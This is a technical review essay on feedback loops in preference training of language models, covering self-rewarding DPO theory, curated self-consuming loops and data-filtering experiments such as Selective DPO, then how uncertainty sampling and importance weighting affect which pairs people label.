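The constant c is the lowest probability that the policy gives its top response on any prompt in any round. The margin γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top response and the runner-up. Only the second term in the brackets contains the starting model's condition number, and that term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that iteration overcomes a poor starting model and describe it as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases.

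The theorem doesn't support the claim about biases. It counts a prompt as a success when the final policy is confident in its own favourite response, without reference to human preferences or correct answers. In the example with two responses, settling on the worse one counts as a success. The effect of the starting model's indecision fades, but its preferences persist because the exact update never changes the order of the responses. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference".

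The fading of the second term can at most halve the bound, however many rounds are added. Because c covers every round, including the start, κ₀ can't exceed 1/c, so the second term is never larger than the first. For the same reason, the paper's formula for how many rounds it takes to suppress the starting model's influence, log(cκ₀)/log(1+√(nc)), is zero or negative.

The bound is also of little use for long responses. In the 100-token case, with a million samples, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the first term alone is about 3.9, ignoring the hidden constants, and a bound above 1 gives no information about a probability. The theorem also assumes that the model class contains the exact optimum of each round. Fu and colleagues work out a version for linear softmax models and leave the extension to full transformers, the architecture of current language models, as an open problem.

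In the proof, β is the strength of the penalty, as in DPO, and the theorem sets it at about 1/√n or less for n samples. With 10,000 samples, β is about 0.01 and the power is about 101, so a single exact round would raise the 55% response to practically 100%.

### Why sharpening can still help

Fu and colleagues build on *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024), which is more explicit about where the benefit would have to come from. Training a model on its own output can't create information the model lacked. But finding a model's most probable response can be computationally intractable, while scoring a given response is easy. Self-training can therefore move the model towards responses it rates highly but rarely produces, which Huang and colleagues call sharpening.

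In their main analysis, the target is the base model's most probable response. One method draws N responses to each prompt and fine-tunes the model on the most probable one. The number of samples needed grows with the same average of 1/probability that Fu and colleagues later use, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case. A second method uses a form of DPO. It needs a margin between the top response and the next, because two nearly tied responses get nearly the same reward. With deliberate exploration, and under extra assumptions about the model class, this method can succeed even when the top response is very rare.

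This analysis covers only how a model reaches its most probable response. Huang and colleagues separately and explicitly assume that this response is good, and they test the assumption on mathematics, logic and science questions. They drew 50 responses per question and kept the most probable. This was more accurate than ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task, and correct responses tended to have higher likelihoods than incorrect ones. Results were mixed compared with greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, although every model improved on at least one task. Fine-tuning on the selected responses also improved accuracy. One small model gained 19% over greedy decoding on a set of hard mathematics problems and 2% on easier school problems.

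In some cases, drawing more responses made accuracy worse. In some of these, the model was weak at the task, so its likelihoods were a poor guide. In others, the rule favoured short responses that skipped the reasoning.

Sharpening can raise average accuracy and still entrench errors. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, each with two possible answers. It gives the right answer 55% of the time on 70 of them and 45% of the time on the other 30, so its accuracy is 52%. Complete sharpening makes the model always give its more likely answer, which raises accuracy to 70% but makes it get the other 30 questions wrong every time. A person checking several samples for one of those 30 questions would have seen the right answer among them before sharpening, but no amount of sampling from the model will produce it afterwards.

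The tasks in these experiments have answers that a program can check, and the models were right often enough for likelihood to be informative. Alignment biases are a harder case because they are typically systematic preferences for the wrong response.

### Errors that DPO inherits from its reference model

In DPO, a model's old preferences can persist even when people supply the labels. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studies ranking accuracy, which is how often a policy gives the chosen response a higher likelihood than the rejected one. Ranking accuracy can be low even where most reward gaps are positive.

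Let c now stand for the reference model's error on a pair: the log-likelihood of the rejected response minus that of the chosen one. Preference perplexity, the policy's own leaning towards the rejected response, then equals c − g/β. The policy ranks the pair correctly when this is zero or less, which means

$$g\ge\beta c,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}\le-\log\sigma(\beta c).$$

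Suppose the reference model favours the wrong response by 20 nats (units of natural logarithm) and β is 0.1. The ranking flips only when g reaches 2, where the loss is 0.13 and the gradient weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12. For an error of 60 nats, both the loss and the weight at the flip are about 0.0025, so training on such a pair nearly stops long before the ranking changes. A smaller β keeps the weight higher, at 0.45 for the 20-nat error when β is 0.01, but the difference in log-likelihood still has to change by 20 nats.

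Perfect optimisation doesn't necessarily remove the error either. If a share α of people prefer the chosen response, the exact optimum of DPO or RLHF satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_c\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

At β = 0.1, a 60% majority shifts the log-ratio by only 4 nats. Overcoming the 20-nat error takes a majority above 88%. This formula requires the true share of people on each side, but most datasets contain only one verdict per pair. DPO treats that verdict as unanimous, which would eventually push the ratio to infinity, but developers stop training well before that.

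Chen, Malladi and colleagues found experimental results that agree with the theory. They trained three models on a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. In the run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked training pairs when the validation loss was lowest. The loss fell mostly because DPO widened the gap on pairs that were already in the right order. Published chat models also ranked pairs poorly, with accuracies below 60% on most common preference datasets.

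A model with low ranking accuracy can still give good answers. Longer responses have lower likelihoods whatever their quality, and the model may never write either response in a pair. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

The finding matters more when likelihoods are used to select the next round's data. If DPO has raised g to 1 on the pair with the 20-nat error, the implicit reward agrees with the label, but the policy still gives the wrong response a log-likelihood 10 nats higher. A scorer that uses the policy's raw likelihoods would select that response. Chen, Malladi and colleagues warn of such feedback loops but do not test one.

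### Loops in which people select the outputs

Another group of theorems assumes a fixed reward instead of the model's own score. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) starts from image generators that offer users several pictures for each request. Users keep one, and the next model trains on the pictures they kept. In the mathematical version, a user sees K outputs and picks one. The probability of picking a given output is proportional to e^r, where r is that output's reward.

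As K becomes large, one round of selection and imitation multiplies each output's probability by e^r, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After t rounds the factor is e^(tr), which matches the RLHF solution with a penalty strength of 1/t. Each round therefore has the same effect as weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model, even though nobody set one. The log-odds change by a constant amount per round, as in the last column of the table, whereas under self-scoring they grow exponentially.

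Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r, where r is an output's reward, rises in every round by an amount that depends on how much rewards vary, until the only outputs left are the highest-reward ones the starting model could produce. When users choose among a finite number K of outputs, no output's probability can grow more than K-fold in a round. With K = 4, a one-in-a-million output therefore needs at least ten rounds to become dominant.

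An apparently neutral reward can favour some outputs over others. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on ten classes of pictures and used a classifier's confidence as the reward, regardless of which class it predicted. The class proportions became increasingly uneven over the rounds because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. This is similar to scoring text by likelihood, except that the classifier was a separate model that stayed fixed.

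When selected outputs made up only a third of the training data and real pictures the rest, the proportions stayed roughly even. A theorem also limits how far the model can move from a reference distribution that makes up part of every round's data. It applies only if selected outputs are less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of outputs users choose from, so the threshold is a quarter when they choose from four. If the reference distribution is the starting model's output, the limit keeps later models close to the starting model, including whatever biases it has.

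These proofs assume that the model fits its training data perfectly, the reward never changes, and curators select honestly. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) drops the assumption of honest curators in experiments on the same kind of pictures. In those experiments, adding a limited amount of real data did not protect the model against hostile selections.

### Two models, or two selectors

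Honest selection can also fail when models learn from each other. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) study two models that each train on real data, synthetic data and synthetic data selected by people, with some of the material coming from the other model. They calculate how the final state changes when one model gets slightly more human-selected data. The direct effect is a shift toward what people selected for, but the exchange between the models rotates and stretches that shift, so the final state can move in the opposite direction.

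The paper's example pairs a text model with an image model, but its numbers make the loop diverge, so it would never reach the final state the paper calculates. A weaker coupling shows the same effect. In this version, two numbers describe the text model's state, only the first measures alignment, and human selection pushes the state by (1, −1). The image model turns any push (u, v) into (0.1u + 0.3v, 0.3u + 0.8v) and passes it back. The first returned push is (−0.2, −0.5), the second is (−0.17, −0.46), and later ones slowly shrink toward zero. Together, the returned pushes lower the first number by more than the original push raised it, so it ends 1.11 below where it started.

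Zhang, Wei and Zhang also simulated a larger system. When the coupling was strong, more human selection for one model improved that model's alignment and reduced the other's. Their theorems require enough real data or weak enough coupling. They also require loss functions with a single bowl-shaped minimum, which neural networks don't have. The gentler example above also falls outside those conditions, but its loop still settles. If a developer's policy and judge learn from each other's output, testing each model's data separately may miss the combined effect.

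*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model whose outputs are selected twice. The model's owner first filters outputs for training. After the model is released, the public decides which of its outputs stay online and enter later training data. If the owner and the public agree on the best outputs, all other outputs disappear exponentially fast. If their favourites partly overlap, only the shared favourites survive. If they have no favourites in common, Falahati and colleagues find that the owner's choice determines what survives and the public can only choose within it.

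The owner's advantage depends on how the public's choices feed back into training. If the owner's and the public's selections only reweighted the same distribution in turn, with very large pools, their order would not matter, and the outputs with the highest combined reward would remain.

Falahati and colleagues also prove that when the selectors have different favourites, no loop of this type can at once preserve each side's distinctive favourites, give both sides equal influence and reach the same result regardless of the starting model. The proof assumes perfect training, fixed rewards and a dataset in which the original human material shrinks to a negligible share. Developers violate the last assumption if they keep adding human data, and the second if they filter with the current policy's likelihoods, because the owner's reward then changes every round.

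### Calibration and fresh human labels

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, prove a limit on bias that holds for any number of rounds. In their loop, the dataset grows each round by m examples with human labels and k examples that the latest model has labelled. They call a training procedure consistently calibrated if the average bias of the model's outputs stays within δ of the bias in its training data, whatever labels those data contain. The total amplification then never exceeds

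$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta.$$

If a tenth of the new labels come from people, the bias can grow to at most ten times the one-round error.

One illustration uses photographs of female healthcare workers that don't show whether each person is a doctor or a nurse, with two thirds labeled "nurse". A classifier that always picks the most likely label calls everyone a nurse, and its labels raise the share of "nurse" labels in the next dataset. A classifier that samples labels in proportion to its probabilities keeps the share at two thirds.

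Self-scoring by likelihood falls between sampling and always taking the top answer. Sampling leaves the probabilities unchanged, always taking the top answer amounts to raising them to an infinite power, and the self-rewarding update raises them to the power 1+β. The update is therefore miscalibrated by design. With β = 1 and two responses, its largest possible error in one round is 15 percentage points, which occurs when the training data favour one response by about 74% to 26%.

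Suppose that in each round, half of the new labels come from people, who choose the first response 55% of the time, and half come from a model that learns the dataset's proportions, squares them and rescales them to sum to one. The loop settles with the model choosing the first response about 84% of the time, just under the 85% that the bound allows. The human labels keep the model from approaching 100%, but it still exaggerates people's slight preference.

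The proof requires the inputs to keep the same distribution and the human labels to keep coming from the original distribution. Preference training breaks the first condition when the policy writes the responses that people compare, because those responses change every round. People who edit or approve a model's suggestions may break the second. In a closed loop with no new human labels, m is zero and the bound is infinite.

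## Experiments that filter a preference dataset once

In a filtering experiment, researchers score a fixed dataset, drop some of the pairs, train a model on the rest and compare it with a model trained on everything. A single round can't test the compounding that the theorems describe, but it can show what a model loses when a scorer chooses its data. The two most detailed experiments support opposite rules. One team got better results by dropping the pairs that were hard for its scorers, and another by training almost entirely on hard pairs.

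### Keeping the easy pairs

Gao and colleagues trained models from four families (Mistral, Qwen, Llama and Gemma), with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, on two public datasets: UltraFeedback and Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, which is smaller and has a better reputation for quality. They ranked the pairs by held-out loss and compared three ways of training: on every pair in random order, on every pair from easy to difficult, and on only the easiest 50% or 60%. Leaving out the difficult pairs helped every model on both datasets. On UltraFeedback, including them lowered the win rate by 9.4% across the four models.

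The harm was greater on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabelled pairs, so bad labels are an obvious possible cause. Reversing all the labels on the hardest 40% had not helped, but that did not rule out bad labels. Gao and colleagues also tried reversing only the UltraFeedback labels that a separate reward model scored as wrong. The win rate rose from 12.5% to 13.1% on Mistral and from 15.5% to 15.9% on Llama, far smaller gains than filtering produced. They also mixed random pairs into every batch, in case the model was forgetting the easy pairs, and tried higher and lower learning rates. Neither change prevented the decline.

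The paper's explanation is that difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. The main evidence is that the best share of the data to keep rises from 64% for the smallest Qwen model to 81% for the largest. Each figure is the peak of a curve fitted to ten runs. The trend is clear, but it may also arise because a larger model is a better scorer, so fewer of the pairs it ranks as difficult are correctly labelled ones it has misjudged. An ideal scorer would rank only the mislabelled pairs as difficult, and the best share to keep would be the share with correct labels. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the scorer and the trained model increased in size together.

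The main results come from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4-Turbo. Training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback raised Mistral's win rate from 12.5% under plain DPO to 28.9%, and Llama's from 15.5% to 25.3%. Some of this gain came from longer answers. On AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for judges' preference for long answers, the gains shrink from 16.4 to 12.0 points for Mistral and from 9.8 to 6.7 for Llama. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses. They also chose the 50% cutoff using results on the same 805 prompts, although with a different judge, so the final scores are probably somewhat too high.

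### Mathematics scores fell as the win rate rose

Gao and colleagues also tested the models on standard benchmarks. The table shows two of them, GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA (a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods). All scores are percentages.

| Model | GSM8K before preference training | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, Selective DPO | TruthfulQA, DPO | TruthfulQA, Selective DPO |
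|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.7 | 30.4 | 14.5 | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.6 | 54.8 | 48.8 | 53.5 | 51.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 81.4 | 82.8 | 80.4 | 60.9 | 63.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.9 | 44.4 | 43.7 | 57.0 | 54.7 |

Mistral's mathematics score fell by half while its win rate more than doubled. When Gao and colleagues kept the easiest 60% of the data instead of 50%, the mathematics score recovered to 28.6. Llama scored 6 points lower than with DPO, but two methods that don't filter the data, including WPO, scored even lower. The changes for Qwen and Gemma were small.

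Gao and colleagues offer two explanations for the fall in Mistral's GSM8K score. One is that mathematics problems are often among the difficult pairs, so the filter removed them. The other is that GSM8K requires the final answer in a fixed format, and the filtered model often got the number right but wrote it in a conversational style. The recovery at 60% fits both, since the model could have learned either mathematics or formatting from the restored pairs. Grading only the numbers in the answers would distinguish between them. The example pairs in the paper's appendix include a correctly labelled sum near the cutoff, but they come from the Argilla dataset, whereas the score fell after training on UltraFeedback.

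Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found no such collapse in a later replication, *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*. They trained Mistral on UltraFeedback using the difficulty scores that Gao and colleagues had released, and it scored 28.5 on GSM8K with Selective DPO and 30.5 with plain DPO. All their GSM8K scores are multiples of 0.5, which suggests that they tested on about 200 questions. The sampling error would then be about 3 points, too small to explain the difference from 14.5. The original fall may therefore depend on details of training or grading, and it isn't a reliable estimate of how much the filter usually lowers scores.

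It still shows how a one-pass experiment can reveal a blind spot. The chat benchmark did not detect the problem, and the average over six standard tests fell by only 2.1 points. A separate mathematics test with known answers made the loss visible. A loss in an area without such a test would have gone unnoticed.

Gao and colleagues ran only one round of filtering, so their experiment can't show drift. If filtering made Mistral worse at mathematics, the model might also become a worse judge of mathematics pairs and drop more of them in the next round.

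### Keeping the hard pairs

Qi and colleagues tested the opposite rule, keeping the 10% of pairs with the lowest reward gaps according to their Llama 3 scorer. They used four datasets of 61,000 to 385,000 pairs: SHP, which contains human preferences, and Skywork, UltraFeedback and RLHFlow, which have synthetic labels. On each, they trained a chat model by applying DPO to the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3, and they also trained a smaller reward model.

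For the chat models trained on Skywork, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 20.6% with the selected tenth and 18.1% with all the data. On UltraFeedback, using the selected tenth instead of all the data raised the raw win rate from 16.8% to 19.5% but left the length-controlled rate at 18.4%. The selected tenth gave better results than the full dataset in seven of eight comparisons.

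A random tenth of Skywork gave a length-controlled win rate of 19.6%, so more than half of the improvement over the full dataset came from using less data rather than from the selection rule. Across the four datasets, the rule added between 0.9 and 1.3 points compared with a random tenth. The paper doesn't report repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of this gain is chance.

To test the reward models, Qi and colleagues used RewardBench, which measures how often a model gives the better of two answers a higher score. They say that their method beats the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases, but in the table of reward-model results it does so in 11 of 20. Its overall accuracy was higher on one dataset, SHP, and lower on the other three. The averages also hide a consistent weakness in reasoning:

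| Dataset | Reasoning accuracy, selected 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Skywork | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| RLHFlow | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The score fell most on Skywork, from 0.84 to 0.61, mostly because there was less data. A random tenth of the dataset reached only 0.63, and the three other selection methods scored between 0.63 and 0.64. RLHFlow is better evidence against the selection rule, because a random tenth almost matched the full dataset there, while the selected tenth was 6 points worse.

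On safety questions, by contrast, the selected tenth gave higher accuracy than both the random tenth and the full dataset, on all four datasets. On Skywork, accuracy was 0.84 with the selected tenth, 0.78 with the random tenth and 0.80 with the full dataset. The pairs that were hardest for the scorer therefore carried useful information about safety but not about reasoning.

These results fit poorly with the explanation that filtering hurts mathematics because mathematics pairs are difficult. If those pairs were difficult for every scorer, a rule that keeps difficult pairs should have improved reasoning. Perhaps these pairs are easy for a stronger scorer, or perhaps the hardest reasoning pairs are often mislabelled. Qi and colleagues repeated the selection on Skywork with a scorer from the Gemma family and another based on Llama 3.1. Reasoning accuracy was 0.61 both times, so a peculiarity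 of the original scorer is an unlikely cause.

Length explains part of the benefit. On Skywork, selecting the longest tenth of pairs raised overall accuracy by 1.1 points over a random tenth, while selecting by reward gap raised it by 4.0.

Qi and colleagues also report beating Selective DPO, but at a setting that disadvantages it. They gave it 10% of the data, whereas Gao and colleagues kept 50% of UltraFeedback and found that keeping too little hurt performance. Qi and colleagues also describe the method as choosing pairs with a large policy margin and low reward-model uncertainty, but the original rule ranks pairs by held-out loss.

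### A second judge and another use for hard pairs

Pang and colleagues compared Selective DPO with plain DPO using GPT-4.1 as the judge. On Llama, filtering raised the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-controlled rate fell from 9.4% to 8.9%. Response length could therefore account for the whole gain in GPT-4.1's judgments. On two other chat benchmarks, the filtered Llama model did about as well as plain DPO. On Mistral, the length-controlled rate fell from 5.1% to 3.9%, and the paper reports two raw rates for the filtered model, one above plain DPO's and one below.

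The new results don't settle whether Selective DPO works. Pang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and one of their training runs seems to have failed. When they started from a version of Llama that had already had extensive chat training, their Selective DPO model had a raw win rate of 1.1%, against 20.3% for DPO. Their results still give good reason to discount the raw win rates in the original paper.

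Pang and colleagues' own method, MixDPO, uses the hard pairs differently. They call a pair hard if a language model gave its two responses nearly equal ratings, so their definition doesn't involve likelihoods. They first confirmed that such pairs are poor training data for DPO. Among three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, DPO performed worst when trained on the set with the closest ratings. A likely reason is that two similar responses share much of their text, so lowering the probability of one can also lower the probability of the other.

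MixDPO trains on the clear-cut pairs with DPO, then fine-tunes the model to imitate the chosen responses in the 7,387 hardest pairs. On Llama, the length-controlled win rate was 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for plain DPO. The rate fell to 6.5% with about 18,700 pairs in the imitation stage, and to 3.8% with about 30,700. The gain also disappeared when Pang and colleagues swapped the hardest tenth of the dataset with the next hardest tenth.

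This shows that preference pairs can contain something useful even when training on them with DPO gives poor results. It is weaker evidence about corrective pairs, because two responses with nearly equal ratings are a close call, whereas the most valuable corrections have a clear winner that the scorer gets wrong.

### Filtering to protect existing abilities

Preference training often makes a model worse at other tasks, an effect called the alignment tax. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, looked for the preference pairs responsible. They compared the starting model's average log-probability per token for the chosen and rejected responses, and gave a pair a high risk score if the model strongly favoured either one. They then divided a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness into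 five equal groups by this score and trained Llama on each. Training on the lowest-risk group reduced the average score on five general tests by 0.08 points, while training on the highest-risk group reduced it by 3.48. The model also learned less about the preferences from the highest-risk group.

Their explanation is that when the model already favours the chosen response, more training pushes it further in the same direction without teaching it much. When it strongly favours the rejected response, reversing that preference requires a large change to its parameters. Their filter, BALIGN, avoids both kinds of pair, along with pairs whose responses differ greatly in length and pairs whose wording resembles the general tests.

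The second kind, pairs that contradict the starting model, matters most for this topic because it includes the corrections to the model's biases. Avoiding large changes to protect a model's knowledge also protects any prejudice that is equally deeply embedded. However, the experiment doesn't measure the harm from training on corrections alone, because the highest-risk group mixes both kinds. The score also penalises agreement more heavily than disagreement. On Llama, a margin of 1 in favour of the chosen response gets the same risk score as a margin of 3 in favour of the rejected one.

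Kim and colleagues compared their filter with several others, including Selective DPO, allowing each only 5% of the data. Preference accuracy is the ranking accuracy described earlier, measured on held-out pairs. The table shows Llama's results as percentage-point changes from the starting model.

| Training data | Helpfulness: preference accuracy | Helpfulness: general ability | Harmlessness: preference accuracy | Harmlessness: general ability |
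|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | +3.8 | −5.4 | +8.7 | −5.4 |
| Random 5% | +3.2 | −2.1 | +7.0 | −1.1 |
| Selective DPO, 5% | +5.6 | −5.2 | +10.5 | −5.4 |
| BALIGN, 5% | +4.6 | −0.9 | +10.8 | −0.9 |

Selective DPO used a twentieth of the data but reduced general ability as much as the full dataset did, and far more than a random subset did. Instruction-following declined most. After training on helpfulness, the model's score on a test of checkable instructions fell from 80.6 to 68.1. Qwen lost 3.4 points of general ability when trained on harmlessness with Selective DPO, more than twice what it lost with the full dataset. A plausible reason is that the easiest pairs resemble one another, so their updates add up instead of partly cancelling.

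The gains in preference accuracy are evidence against a strong form of the entrenchment worry. Llama initially gave the chosen response the higher likelihood in only 45% of the harmlessness pairs. Selective DPO raised this to 56%, compared with 54% from training on all the pairs, even though it drops the pairs that contradict its scorers. But the test pairs came from the same source as the training pairs. A filter that keeps common patterns will do well on this test even if it discards every rare correction, because rare patterns contribute little to the average.

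### Why opposite rules can both succeed

Part of the conflict comes from the term "small margin", which can mean either that an outside judge gives two responses similar scores or that the model's implicit rewards for them are similar. *Less is More* (2025), which proposes combining the two measures, found only a weak correlation between them. Some pairs with high implicit margins had strongly negative outside margins, and vice versa.

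When an outside reward model measures the margin between two responses, the evidence favours pairs with a large margin. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) generated 200 responses to each prompt and built pairs from different parts of the range of reward scores. The best pairs usually combined a response two standard deviations above the average with one two standard deviations below it. Pairs of high-scoring responses did much worse.

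*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) concludes that the best pairs have a large outside margin and a small implicit one, because they have a clear winner that the model hasn't learned yet. But the proposed score uses absolute values, so a model that is confidently wrong about a pair gets the same implicit margin as one that is confidently right. The score therefore penalizes pairs that would correct the model's confident mistakes, which are the most valuable pairs when the model has a blind spot. The rule in *Less is More* has a similar problem. It gives low priority to any pair that either source scores poorly, so a pair that the model rejects ranks low even if the outside score strongly favors it.

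Gao and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both use implicit rewards, so the definition of margin doesn't explain why they disagree. Their scorers differ, however. Gao and colleagues train theirs on the dataset being filtered, whereas Qi and colleagues use a model already trained on other preference data. A negative gap from that model may only reflect a difference between its earlier training data and the new dataset, and such pairs could be correctly labelled and easy to learn.

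*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence that pairs at both ends of the ranking make poor training data. It estimates each pair's influence, meaning how closely the update from that pair matches the update that would reduce the loss on a validation set. It then divides 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into three groups by influence and continues training two small models on each group. Training on the low-influence group raised held-out loss. The high-influence group lowered it at first but then led to overfitting, and only the middle group lowered it steadily.

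Influence rose with the reward gap, with a correlation of about 0.67 on one model, which suggests keeping pairs from the middle. This result supports dropping the hardest pairs, as Gao and colleagues do, but it doesn't support training on only the lowest tenth, unless pairs that are hard for one model are of medium difficulty for another. The paper found that a pair can help one model and harm another, but Gao and colleagues found that pairs that were easy for small models were usually easy for larger ones too. Ordering the data for a 7-billion-parameter model by a 3-billion-parameter model's scores helped, but less than using the larger model's own scores.

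Influence is also a limited guide to quality because it measures agreement with the validation labels. A pair that corrects a bias those labels share would look harmful.

Label noise probably matters as well. *$\xi$-DPO* (2026) examines how much training should downweight pairs that already have large gaps. It recommends filtering out more of the well-separated pairs when gaps are generally small and the rankings reliable, and keeping more of them when gaps are generally large, to compensate for weak or wrongly ordered pairs. By this reasoning, Qi and colleagues' rule should do best on clean data and Gao and colleagues' on noisy data. UltraFeedback, the one large dataset both groups used, loosely fits this pattern. It is known to be noisy, and training on the hard tenth gave no length-controlled gain over training on the full dataset.

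The amount of data kept also differs. When a random tenth performs as well as the full dataset, almost any sensible rule can appear to beat full training, so the filters in both papers need to be compared with a random subset of the same size. Qi and colleagues make this comparison throughout. Kim and colleagues make it for Selective DPO, where filtering clearly improved preference accuracy. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, however, the method they call Selective DPO never beat a random tenth on length-controlled win rate. The two results are compatible if the easiest pairs teach a model to predict a dataset's typical labels without making it better at chat.

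The choice of judge can change scores by more than the choice of data. Gao and colleagues took their DPO baseline from the paper that introduced SimPO, a variant of DPO, and Pang and colleagues tested the models released with that paper. Gao and colleagues report length-controlled win rates of 15.1% for the Mistral model and 18.2% for Llama, while Pang and colleagues report 5.1% and 9.4%. The models were probably the same, but differences in how the researchers generated the answers may have contributed to the gap.

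A direct test would compare the two rules using the same scorer, dataset, share of data and judge. None of these papers runs that test with Selective DPO in its original form. Until someone does, each rule's success is weak evidence about which pairs are valuable in general.

### Whose preferences the filters discard

None of these filtering experiments measured whether the discarded pairs expressed particular social or political values, or came from particular groups of people. The closest evidence comes from tests of the trained models, which don't show which views the filter removed. Selective DPO lowered TruthfulQA scores by 1 to 2 points on three of the four models and raised them by 3 points on Qwen. Keeping the hard pairs improved reward-model accuracy on safety.

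*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect that some preferences of minority groups differ from a general reward model's judgments. Its method adapts reward models to these groups. It uses a general reward model to judge each pair that members of a group have labelled, then keeps only the pairs where the model's judgment differs from theirs. It treats these disagreements as the group's distinctive preferences and the rest as generic. Only a third to a half of the data remains, and the paper reports large gains in data efficiency.

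A filter favouring agreement would tend to remove those pairs if the general model were its scorer. A minority preference and a labelling mistake both appear as disagreement. The method treats disagreements as expressions of culture, while Selective DPO drops whatever its scorers fail to predict. Neither approach can be right for every pair, and the proportions of minority preferences and mistakes will vary between datasets.

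Researchers have audited pretraining data in this way. *AboutMe* (2024) used the self-descriptions on websites' "about" pages to sort the sites by social characteristics, then measured which groups' pages common quality filters removed. A similar audit of preference data would compare discarded and retained pairs by the labellers' backgrounds or by the values at stake. Datasets such as UltraFeedback allow only the comparison by values, because a language model supplied the ratings.

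## Experiments in which the model chooses what people label

Filters work on pairs that people have already labelled. In active learning, a developer uses the model's scores earlier, to choose which unlabelled examples to send for labelling. People's labels can contradict the model, but only on the examples they are sent.

### What uncertainty sampling never asks about

The standard rule, uncertainty sampling, selects examples for people to label where the model's prediction is closest to even. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy, the average of −log p over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. With two outcomes, entropy is 0.69 at 50–50, 0.67 at 60–40 and 0.06 at 99–1.

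Suppose a developer has 1,000 unlabelled pairs of responses and can afford to have people label 50. In 900 of the pairs, the scorer assigns a 99% probability to the response people would prefer. In another 60, it assigns 60% to one response, and people would prefer that response in 36 of them. In the last 40, a user repeats a medical myth and the scorer assigns 99% to the response that agrees with it, but people would always prefer the response that corrects it.

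Uncertainty sampling uses all 50 labels on the group of 60. The scorer's own probabilities imply that it is wrong on 0.4 of the medical pairs, but it is wrong on all 40, and this goes undetected because no medical pair is labeled. A random sample of 50 pairs would include two medical pairs on average and would have an 88% chance of including at least one.

If each round of 50 labels comes with a fresh pool, the error can remain after any number of labels, because every pool contains enough uncertain pairs to fill the round. Training on those pairs might lower the scorer's confidence about medicine, since a neural network uses the same parameters for every topic, but the rule doesn't ensure this.

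### Weighting by the inverse of the chance of selection

The pairs chosen for labeling also misrepresent the pool. In the example, the scorer is wrong on 64 of the 1,000 pairs, or 6.4%, but on about 40% of the pairs that uncertainty sampling selects. The usual remedy is to select pairs at random with unequal but known probabilities, then weight each label by the inverse of the probability that its pair was selected. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford) uses this idea in a learning method that is statistically consistent, meaning that its errors approach the lowest achievable level as labels accumulate.

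Suppose the developer now selects each uncertain pair with probability 1/2 and every other pair with probability 1/47. The developer still gets 50 labels on average.

| Group | Pairs | Weight per label | Expected labels | Expected errors found | Errors after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 60 | 2 | 30 | 12 | 24 |
| Confident and right | 900 | 47 | 19.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Confident and wrong | 40 | 47 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 40 |

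Without weights, the scorer's error rate appears to be 25.7%. With weights, the estimate matches the true rate of 6.4% only on average. There is a 42% chance that the sample contains no medical pairs, which gives an estimate of about 2.4%, and each medical pair in the sample adds 4.7 points.

In practice, developers usually draw examples one after another from a fixed pool, without putting them back, and simple inverse weights are then no longer exact. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights for this case. For the m-th of M examples drawn from a pool of N, the weight is

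$$v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right),$$

where q_m is the probability with which that example was the next to be drawn. If all the remaining examples are equally likely, every weight is 1. If the first draw picks any given uncertain pair with a probability of 1/120 and any other given pair with a probability of 1/1,880, the weights are 0.16 and 1.84.

Reweighting cannot correct for examples that have no chance of being selected. Farquhar and colleagues show that the estimate then leaves out exactly what those examples contribute to the average loss. Strict uncertainty sampling would miss the 40 medical errors and so understate the error rate by 4 percentage points.

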